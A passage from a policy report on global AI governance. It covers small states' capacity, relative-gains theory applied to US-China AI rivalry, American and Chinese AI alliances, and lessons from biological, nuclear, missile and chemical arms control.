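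States with little capacity also want access to models and some control over them. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that a country buying an AI service should be able to shut off its access in an emergency, and that this should be a condition of the sale. Small states would find it hard to win such terms alone. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes many countries as choosing between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones, neither of which they fully control. It recommends coalitions that pool computing resources and expertise. It also supports a Costa Rican suggestion that countries agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Such an agreement would cost little and would let a small regulator use tests done elsewhere.

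Some of these requests would directly improve safety, such as money for evaluators and response teams, while others would mainly help countries benefit from AI. A regional pool of processors, for example, could train a farming model in a local language without improving anyone's ability to handle a cyberattack. A donor worried only about weakest links would pay for the response teams first. But evaluators need some compute to practise on, and The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026) reports a Bahamian minister's warning that access to technology will mean little without the capacity to use and sustain it. Governments may also take on safety duties more willingly if they get something they want in return.

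Restrictions on open-weight models could conflict with efforts to build AI capacity. In Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the UN panel says countries can adapt open models at modest cost, using rented compute and local data. A broad restriction on publishing model weights would prevent this, but restricting only the most dangerous models would still allow most of it, at least for narrow tasks such as crop advice or medical triage.

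### The charge that a few countries write the rules

Many governments suspect that safety rules will preserve the lead of the countries that write them. Yao et al. (2026) of Fudan University in Shanghai argue in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* that a few countries and companies dominate both standard-setting and computing power, and that developing countries may remain "data providers, market consumers, and rule adopters". They want aid to build lasting local abilities instead of dependence on equipment and platforms. Their report also has a diplomatic purpose, since it presents China as a leading provider of that aid, including through its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization.

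Evidence supports the complaint about exclusion. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention. Schwab and colleagues note that five were Latin American and the rest were high-income countries. No state from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part. Cameroon and Ghana did not join the responsible committee as observers until 2025, after the text was final. Exclusion can also make the rules worse, since negotiators who work in English may not think to check how well safeguards work in languages such as Hausa.

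Defenders of small groups reply that they work faster, and that the countries where companies build frontier models know most about them. Best-shot tasks, where the most successful single effort determines the result, don't require 193 governments to agree. The New Delhi declaration gained wide participation partly by leaving out frontier risks. Weak rules may do the most harm to the states with the least say, because those states are least able to absorb a failure.

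This reply is convincing for a limit on frontier training, which would restrict a handful of developers and protect everyone else. It is much weaker for rules that every government would have to implement, such as incident reporting or controls on misuse. A ministry that had no part in designing a reporting form has little reason to prioritize filling it in. In GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*, Guterres says that the UN dialogue gives every country a seat at the table "for the first time". That seat is of limited value to governments without diplomats to fill it, so any solution must also address that shortage.

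### Resolution 1540: one duty for every state

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is the closest security precedent for giving every state the same duty and offering help to those that cannot meet it. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, shortly after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network was exposed for selling nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The network had ordered centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia, which had no nuclear weapons programme and no comprehensive export-control law. Strict controls in Germany or the United States could not stop a sale that went through Malaysia.

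The resolution mainly requires states not to support non-state groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to pass and enforce laws against such groups making, acquiring or using them. States must also control the relevant materials by accounting for them, guarding them, policing borders and regulating exports. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so these duties bind all UN members without signature or ratification. The resolution recognises that some states may need assistance and invites others to provide it, but does not oblige anyone to pay.

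The Council asked for first reports within six months. Two years after adoption, 129 states had reported and 62 had not, most of them in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Nearly all states eventually met the reporting requirement, and the number that had never reported fell to 17 by 2016 and below ten by 2022.

Implementation has been slower and less even. The committee that oversees the resolution has generally found more progress on prohibitions than on practical controls, and less on biological materials than on nuclear ones. Practical controls require paying guards, laboratory inspectors and customs officers every year, while a parliament can pass a prohibition once. Many governments also saw terrorism with such weapons as remote compared with ordinary crime or disease, and some resented having the Council legislate for them.

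The assistance system was also weak. The committee passes requests to possible donors but has no large fund of its own, and many requests were too vague for a donor to act on. Caribbean states did better by sharing a regional coordinator and linking the work to border security and trafficking, which they already cared about. Regional pools of AI evaluators could work similarly.

This record suggests that a universal duty on AI could get governments to write laws and file reports, but that practical controls would need steady money. Resolution 1540 targets non-state groups and does not restrict the permanent members' own arsenals, which presumably made it easier for them to agree. The great powers might accept a similar resolution requiring every state to act against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI. It would do little to restrain American or Chinese frontier development, and it would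 strengthen the complaint that a few powers make rules for everyone else.

### Telling "cannot" from "will not"

A government that says it cannot comply may be unable to, unwilling to, or both. Malaysia passed a comprehensive export-control law only in 2010, six years after Resolution 1540. It had a capable civil service and a large electronics industry throughout, so the delay probably reflected its priorities as well as its means. Haiti and North Korea both went many years without reporting, so a count of missing reports doesn't show which states were unable to comply and which were unwilling.

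Outsiders can learn whether a government is unable or unwilling to comply by offering it help, but how much they learn depends on the kind of help. Suppose they think a government is equally likely to be unable or unwilling to supervise its data centres, and they offer inspectors to work inside its ministry. Suppose also that a government that is unable would accept nine times in ten, and one that is unwilling three times in ten. If the government accepts, the chance that it is unable rises from 50% to 75% (0.45/0.60). If it refuses, the chance falls to about 13% (0.05/0.40).

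An offer of cash would reveal much less than an offer of staff about whether a government is unable or unwilling to comply, because unwilling governments also want money. In an invented example, half of non-compliant governments lack capacity, and these accept cash nine times in ten, while unwilling governments accept it eight times in ten. Acceptance then raises the chance that a government lacks capacity from 50% to only 53% (0.45/0.85). A government might also refuse foreign inspectors because it fears spying, as Iraq did. Offering staff from a neutral or neighbouring country would reduce that problem.

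Outsiders can also judge whether a state lacks capacity or will by checking whether it meets duties that require few resources, such as naming an emergency contact. A government that has not named one after several requests, but sends large delegations to investment fairs, probably has the means to comply. Detailed requests for help suggest willingness, because a ministry that asks for four malware analysts and a testing licence has evidently thought about the work. Progress after help arrives is stronger evidence, but it comes late.

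Domestic politics may explain a state's failure to comply better than a lack of resources does. Chile's AI bill would impose testing duties on developers, but two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect it to advance in its present form. They said the government that took office in March 2026 had not supported it, and one added that business, academics and civil society had all opposed it at hearings. Foreign training for Chilean regulators would not win the bill more support.

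How much benefit of the doubt a state gets should depend on what it controls. A poor country that files no incident reports deserves patience and a response team, but a country that hosts a data centre large enough for frontier training has much less excuse, because the project could pay for supervision. A fee of 0.1% on a $5 billion facility would raise $5 million, enough in most countries to employ a small team of inspectors for several years.

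## States that treat AI as a strategic asset

A government treats AI as a strategic asset when it values AI for the power it gives over rivals, beyond its direct benefits. Such a government is likely to refuse a safety rule that would help a rival more, even if it could carry out the rule and agrees that the rule would make it safer.

Under ordinary industrial policy, a government subsidises chip factories for jobs and tax revenue. It loses little if a neighbour's factories prosper too, and it wants its firms to sell to anyone who can pay. A government that sees chips as a strategic asset will give up sales to keep a rival from getting them. Most large states have both motives, often stated in the same document, so accepting a loss to slow a rival and protect a lead is better evidence of the strategic motive than subsidies are.

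### Relative gains

A state's relative gain is how much it gains compared with a rival, as opposed to how much it gains in itself. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states often turn down profitable agreements because a partner would profit more. Grieco put the value of an agreement to a state as:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* is how much the state minds falling behind. Grieco expected *k* to be higher between old adversaries than between allies, and higher in military matters than in economic ones.

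The table applies the formula to three possible rules between the United States and China. The gains are invented, and having no agreement is worth 0 to both.

| Rule | Gain (US / China) | Value if *k* = 1 | Value if *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep weapons knowledge from terrorists | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
| Share methods for testing and securing models | 3 / 5 | 1 / 7 | −1 / 9 |
| Freeze frontier training | 5 / 2 | 8 / −1 | 11 / −4 |

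Both countries gain from every rule, so they would adopt all three if neither cared about the other's gains. Sharing helps China more because China is behind and has more to learn. The value of sharing to the United States is 3 − 2*k*, so the United States refuses it once *k* exceeds 1.5. The freeze preserves the American lead, so China refuses it once *k* exceeds two thirds. Both countries accept the rule on terrorists at any value of *k* because it leaves the gap between them unchanged.

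Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that such concerns block cooperation mainly when two states face each other alone. Suppose that a third power worries the United States as much as China does, and gains nothing from the sharing agreement. The United States' gain of 3 now exceeds its rivals' average of 2.5, so it accepts at any value of *k*. Among many powers, a state that refuses to cooperate may also fall behind states that cooperate.

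Grieco's main evidence came from trade codes that the United States and the European Community agreed to in 1979. Grieco concluded that some of the codes worked badly because the Europeans feared the Americans would gain more, even though they were allies. Cooperation on frontier AI should be harder because the two leading states are rivals. They also hold about 90% of the leading supercomputing capacity, which is close to the two-state situation where Snidal accepted that relative gains matter most.

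Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in 1991 that a state should care about a rival's gains because the rival might use them in a war, so the concern fades when states would lose more than they gained by using force. For AI, the strength of the concern depends partly on the dispute over whether a small lead would let one state dominate another. A government that thinks it would has good reason for a high *k*.

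### American doctrine

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by President Donald Trump that the country must have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan therefore aims to sell complete packages of American chips, models and software to every country willing to join an "AI alliance", while denying adversaries advanced computing power. It warns that foreign customers would turn to rivals if the United States did not meet their demand.

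Much of the plan is ordinary industrial policy, such as apprenticeships and a bigger electricity grid. It also includes safety measures, such as testing whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. The White House justifies these tests partly on the grounds that American models are ahead, so dangers found in them are likely to show what adversaries will soon have. It is much less supportive of international rules, arguing that many efforts by bodies such as the UN, the G7 and the G20 have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have let Chinese companies influence standards for surveillance.

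On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a leading American developer, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were already on sale. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The company disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

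Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Outsiders could not check this account because the government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) analysed it.

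Nationality was an odd test if officials mainly feared misuse, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. As Anthropic described it, the order would also have shut out British staff at the UK's AI safety institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. But officials may have used export law only because it was the quickest tool available. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was needed. The department withdrew the controls within three weeks. In the announcement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to the bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks", the usual term for the danger that controlled goods will reach the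 wrong users.

The withdrawal hurt the other half of American strategy, which is to make the world depend on American AI. Capelouto (2026), in *Token diplomacy*, reports that the withdrawal massively disrupted foreign companies and governments that used the models, and strengthened their wish for technological independence. A Brookings article by Cameron Kerry said in its title that the embargo "scorches" the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

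The government has also gained influence over who sees new models first. The June executive order on early access requires agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Developers whose models meet the threshold may work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under government pressure, at first released its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that federal officials had vetted. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement is "voluntary" in name only, and adds that officials reportedly settled the details in August but declined to publish them.

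Safety advocates had long wanted testing before release. But secrecy limits its value to other countries, which cannot rely on a classified benchmark whose results they never see.

### Pax Silica

The State Department is pursuing the planned alliance mainly through Pax Silica, a group it launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. The founding text, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, refers to Trump's call for "enduring economic alliances" that promote trusted technology. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the group, justified it at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, by saying that opponents were using supply chains for political coercion and that "dependency is being used as a leash". He argued that the United States therefore had to win the races for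 the best technology, market share and secure supplies.

By mid-2026 the group had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean considers the group the best available for its purpose, but reports complaints that it is non-binding, lacks focus, and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

Ten members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed to protect two kinds of strategic asset: sensitive technology that could give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, and critical infrastructure such as ports, power networks and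 data systems. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which hold two of the tightest bottlenecks in chipmaking, did not sign.

"Security" in this declaration mostly means protecting AI from thieves and hostile states. One of the five proposed working groups, on security and resilience, could perhaps take up dangerous model behaviour, while another is devoted to "pro-innovation" policy. The commitments are also limited so far. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the declaration does not name China. It also could not establish how much Congress had approved, or the department had spent, of a $250 million fund announced in March.

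### Chinese doctrine

Chinese documents avoid the language of dominance. The government plan in *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". At the World AI Conference in Shanghai (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026), President Xi urged countries to encourage open source, keep AI "always under human control" and oppose "overstretching the national security concept", the last evidently a criticism of Washington. He appealed to fairness, arguing that without help poorer countries could suffer a "new historical injustice". China offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and promised to bring its AI weather-warning system to 30 countries.

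Much of this offer's appeal comes from open-weight models, because a ministry that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing later decides. Capelouto describes Chinese officials and executives at a UN conference in Geneva pitching such models to ministers from Pakistan, Russia and Zambia. Wang Jian, a computer scientist who heads a government-backed institute, compared AI to energy as a resource that China could supply.

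The models also bring China influence. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, Kendra Schaefer calls their popularity a rare opportunity to cultivate global dependency on Chinese technology. A US State Department spokesperson similarly warned Capelouto that promises of partnership "give way to dependency". The US government would struggle to object to the method in principle, since its own plan describes open models as having geostrategic value.

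What China does when openness means losing an advantage could show which motive is stronger. Rebecca Arcesati, another DigiChina contributor, mentions media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some of its open models. Arcesati writes that it is unclear whether this reflects worry about unsafe AI or about leaking know-how. Outsiders had the same difficulty interpreting the American order in June.

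China has responded to American leadership with the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more countries soon joined, bringing the total to 37, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

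WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Its priorities are training and technology for developing countries, matching AI suppliers with users, and supporting the UN's work. The agreement refers to reducing risks and promoting safe AI, but frontier testing is not a listed priority. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European industry, leaves open whether members will have real influence or simply adopt Chinese-led standards. Schaefer finds the offer more attractive than China's earlier attempts at such bodies, which mostly disappointed. Kyle Chan, a technology analyst quoted by Capelouto, thinks China's AI diplomacy still lacks substance.

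### Sovereign AI and hedging

Many middle powers want "sovereign AI", meaning systems they can run and control without a foreign supplier's permission. They mainly worry that others could use AI to gain power over them. The June withdrawal showed that an American order could remove a model overnight. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) treats American controls on new models as a question of sovereignty for other countries.

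Chinese models raise different worries. Some governments and institutions appear less concerned, but many of the officials and experts Capelouto spoke to in Geneva seemed wary of models that followed Beijing's line on sensitive subjects and whose developers had not disclosed the training data. An agency planning semiconductor policy, for example, might not want China's views on Taiwan to influence its analysis. Taiwan is developing a language model based on its own government data and minority languages, according to DigiChina's Johanna Costigan.

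Full independence is too expensive for most countries, so they hedge by using several suppliers. Tanzania joined WAICO, and Chinese companies built its national fibre network, yet a senior Tanzanian official told Capelouto that "America leads the pack". The official is developing a sovereign system on which local companies could use American or Chinese models. Cameroon, a founding member of WAICO, is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration but seems comfortable using Chinese AI in its localised models.

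A September report by the think tank CSIS found that many middle powers were "joining everything" in the debate over AI regulation. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, cited the finding in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* to argue against Pax Silica. But the membership lists of Pax Silica and its rival, WAICO, fit this finding poorly. Of the 20 Pax Silica members that The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) named in June, only Kazakhstan is also among WAICO's 37 members. Countries apparently hedge more when choosing technology than when joining these two groups.

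Aligning with a major power on AI can also be unpopular at home. Tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026).

Snidal's argument applies well to these countries because they deal with many partners. Kenya, for example, loses little if Indonesia gains more from a testing agreement. These countries therefore have less reason than the great powers to reject a safety rule because others would gain more from it, though they have good reason to reject one that would let a supplier cut them off.

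### Does strategic value rule out safety cooperation?

Rivals can want to prevent the same disasters. Xi called for early warning systems, emergency response and measures to "forestall loss of control". The American plan would require federally funded laboratories to order synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. Stopping terrorists from making a pathogen gives neither country a lead over the other. The White House says it will be essential for allies and partners to adopt such screening, but does not mention working with China. This omission is a weakness even from a purely American point of view, because a terrorist could order from any supplier that did not screen, including a Chinese one.

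A state may also take safety more seriously as it grows stronger in AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, tells DigiChina that Chinese leaders gave the safety of advanced models low priority while China's models lagged, but talk more about the risks as those models approach the frontier. Lu thinks this may be one of the few areas where American and Chinese interests are beginning to overlap, but is unsure whether action will follow. Arcesati adds that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology, so the two countries may both call for control while disagreeing about the danger.

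Even talks about a shared danger can reveal secrets. Test results show what a model can do, and anyone who receives a detailed warning about a jailbreak learns how to perform it. The American plan directs intelligence agencies to gather information on foreign frontier projects, so Chinese officials have reason to suspect that what they disclose in a safety meeting will be used for other purposes. This is a reason to start with subjects that need little disclosure, such as screening orders for genetic material or agreeing whom to call after an accident.

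A harder objection to rules that slow AI development is that they could lock in one country's lead. Trump has argued that regulation could let China overtake the United States, and has repeatedly said that whoever leads in AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown in September 2026, China's state-run Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook". The criticism had some basis, because Amodei also wanted to keep American restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

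Countries outside the rivalry share this suspicion. Pakistan has warned at the UN Security Council that safety could be used to deny technology to others. The June order makes that warning hard to dismiss, because it excluded people by nationality in response to what was apparently a safety concern.

A rule cannot put both rivals behind each other, because any lead the United States loses improves China's relative position. Trump was judging a proposal to regulate American companies, while the Global Times was judging one to slow development while keeping chip controls. But if both governments rejected the same rule because they said it would put them behind, at least one would be mistaken or making an excuse, unless each expected the other to cheat.

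Which country loses more from a safety rule depends on what the rule covers. A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would probably hurt China more than the United States, because open models are central to China's diplomacy while most American frontier models are closed. The United States would probably lose more from a duty to share safety methods. Countries that treat AI as a strategic asset can therefore still cooperate on safety, but rules that burden one side more are much harder to agree on than rules that burden both equally. In September 2026, innovation ministers from the G20, including China's, agreed on a statement on emerging technologies. *China built an AI empire for the global south* (Washington Examiner, 2026) lists its subjects as innovation policy, skills, intellectual property, standards and investment, none of which requires a country to restrain its frontier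 development.

Combining lopsided rules can make agreement easier when they favour different sides. In the invented example, sharing safety methods and freezing frontier training would together give the United States 8 and China 7. The package would be worth 7 − *k* to China, so China would accept it at any *k* up to 7, but it would reject the freeze alone at any *k* above two thirds. Washington would probably want to release its safety methods in stages, because it could not take them back if China later abandoned the freeze.

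## What arms control shows

Rival governments have made unequal bargains over weapons since the 1960s, and some lasted for decades. Four cases are useful for thinking about AI because each broke down at a different point.

| Agreement | In force | Inspections | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | None | A secret Soviet programme |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | Civilian nuclear material | Iraq's hidden programme and North Korea's exit |
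| US-Soviet and US-Russian missile treaties | 1972 to 2026, with gaps | Satellites, later site visits | Withdrawal, then expiry with no successor |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Since 1997 | Stockpiles and chemical plants | Syria's use of chemical weapons |

In nearly every one of these cases, a government chose to break, leave or stay outside the rules, usually because it valued the power the weapon gave it over an enemy. A lack of capacity explains few of them.

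### Biological weapons: a ban nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972, forbids every member to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, with no exemption for the great powers. It has no inspections. *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg, 1996) attributes this to the Soviet Union's refusal to accept on-site checks until the second half of the 1980s. The United States had renounced these weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks before the treaty took effect. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to build a large new weapons programme based on genetic engineering. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network with 30,000 to 40,000 staff, which engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics.

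*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) identifies six factors behind the Soviet decision to start a new biological weapons programme. An older programme already employed people who could argue for a new one, and a large civilian biotechnology industry could hide it. Leading scientists wanted money for genetic engineering, and the surest way to get funding was to tell the Politburo that the Americans were using the technology to make weapons. The armed forces habitually copied new Western technology. Planners also thought that germs unknown to anyone else might prove decisive in a war with the United States or China, and they had a good chance of keeping the programme secret.

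The American decision to give up biological weapons did not reassure the Soviets. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured a former weapons laboratory that was becoming a cancer research centre, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing. Zilinskas thinks intelligence chiefs knew the programme had ended, but that exaggerated reports probably helped win over sceptical generals. AI laboratories that want government money have a similar reason to exaggerate a foreign rival's progress.

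These motives are partly guesswork, because the Soviet documents are still secret and most of the scientists who have talked were civilians with no access to the top decisions. It is clearer that officials chose the programme deliberately for its strategic value. Because the ban was about to make the work illegal, they classified it more highly than nuclear weapons and gave up any hope of deterring enemies with it. Its remaining value was surprise, which would also be the main attraction of a hidden AI project.

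The United States reported Soviet violations every year from 1984, but the decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, when the treaty was 17 years old. If a secret AI project could become decisive in 12 months, as Gan assumes in his example, detection that slow would come too late.

Incapacity may have mattered more after the Soviet Union collapsed. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the work to stop, but two years later American officials complained that the decrees "have not filtered down to the working levels". Western visitors saw some nominally civilian sites, but by May 1996 they had not entered a military one. Zilinskas blames the defence ministry for undermining Yeltsin, whereas Leitenberg doubts that the political leadership was in a hurry either. If Zilinskas is right, a government can lack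 the capacity to comply because it does not control its own armed forces, and foreign training would do little to fix that. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia again said that the programme had only ever been defensive.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are still discussing how to check compliance. After a session in August 2026, they had five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations for a review conference in 2027, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

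### Nuclear weapons: technology in return for restraint

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency account for their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology and were promised help in using it. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons, but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

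Iraq ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly in other buildings at the same site. States had given the inspectors the job of checking that declared material stayed where it should, and little power to look for anything else. Inspectors with much wider powers uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

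Governments responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each state can sign with the agency. It obliges the state to report far more about its nuclear industry and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take samples of dust and soil. More than 140 states have brought one into force, but it remains voluntary. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would leave the same gap that Iraq exploited. But it took a war to expose that gap, and most governments accepted the protocol only because they had seen what inspectors missed under the old system.

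North Korea is a more troubling case, because inspectors caught it early and it still built a bomb. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992, and their samples soon indicated that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed after the United States accused it in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea withdrew from the treaty in January 2003, arguing that it owed only one more day of notice, and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

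Other states therefore had about 14 years between the first evidence and the test, but the time was of little use because they had no effective response they were willing to carry out. An attack might have led to the shelling of Seoul, and sanctions did not change the government's mind. An AI agreement would face the same problem if the only effective response to a breach were to attack a nuclear-armed state's data centres.

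India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons and Israel is widely believed to have them, so all three count as defectors in the sense used here, even though they broke no promise to the treaty's members. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and supplier states responded by coordinating their export controls.

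Still, the treaty's record is better than these cases suggest. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the treaty in 1991. The treaty is only part of the explanation, because American security guarantees removed much of the reason for Germany, Japan and South Korea to build a bomb, and Washington also pressed Taiwan and South Korea to abandon secret weapons work.

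Trading technology for restraint is attractive for AI because so many governments want compute and models more than they want safety rules. The trade gives suppliers more influence when they can stop supplying. A power reactor needs fuel for decades, and rented compute also depends on continued supply, but a downloaded open-weight model does not.

### Missiles: limits that both sides could count

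In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. They checked the freeze with spy satellites, which each side promised not to obstruct. But the agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries later added thousands by fitting several to each missile.

A limit on chips could fail in much the same way if better algorithms let each chip do more. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halved every year, a fixed limit on compute would allow eight times as much effective training after three years, even if everyone obeyed it.

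Later treaties were stricter. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries exchanged data twice a year, and each could make up to 18 annual inspections. Inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. This greatly eased the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

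The United States and Russia were both still able to comply with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and New START when those treaties ended. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. American officials also objected that China was free to build such missiles because the treaty did not bind it. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, but said it would stay within the treaty's numerical limits.

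New START expired on 5 February 2026 and nothing has replaced it. Two days later, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while Washington and Moscow talked. After the six months, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported only that Moscow had offered to keep the old limits and Washington had declined. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) confirms that there were still no negotiations with Russia or China in December.

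Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi discussed nuclear weapons as a group for the first time in an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms-control talks or timetable, and that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. The same three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms-control agreements, says that dialogue has produced no tangible results on arms control.

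The association blames Trump for squandering chances to keep the limits. That criticism is fair with respect to the numerical limits, but Russia had already stopped the inspections and data exchanges that gave outsiders confidence in them. Both governments chose to let the system decay. China's growing arsenal probably mattered too, because a limit between two countries is worth less to each of them when a third is catching up. The United States and China dominate AI computing, so a two-party deal is possible now, but they can't assume their dominance will last.

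### Chemical weapons: inspectors without an enforcer

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspections of any global treaty banning a class of weapon. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Inspectors also visit chemical plants, and any member can request a challenge inspection in another, though none ever has. By July 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes.

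Syria stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2013. In August of that year, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria then joined the convention under a deal between the United States and Russia, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and let foreign ships remove them. The case supports the enforcement school more than the managerial school, because Syria had refused to join for 16 years and agreed within weeks of the threat. Managerial scholars could still point to the technical help that made the removal possible during a civil war.

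Syria did not give up all its chemical weapons. International investigators concluded that government forces later dropped chlorine on several towns and used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, killing more than 80 people. Russia, Syria's ally, then used its veto in the UN Security Council to end the investigators' mandate. Other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to let the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, name the culprits itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. President Bashar al-Assad remained in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

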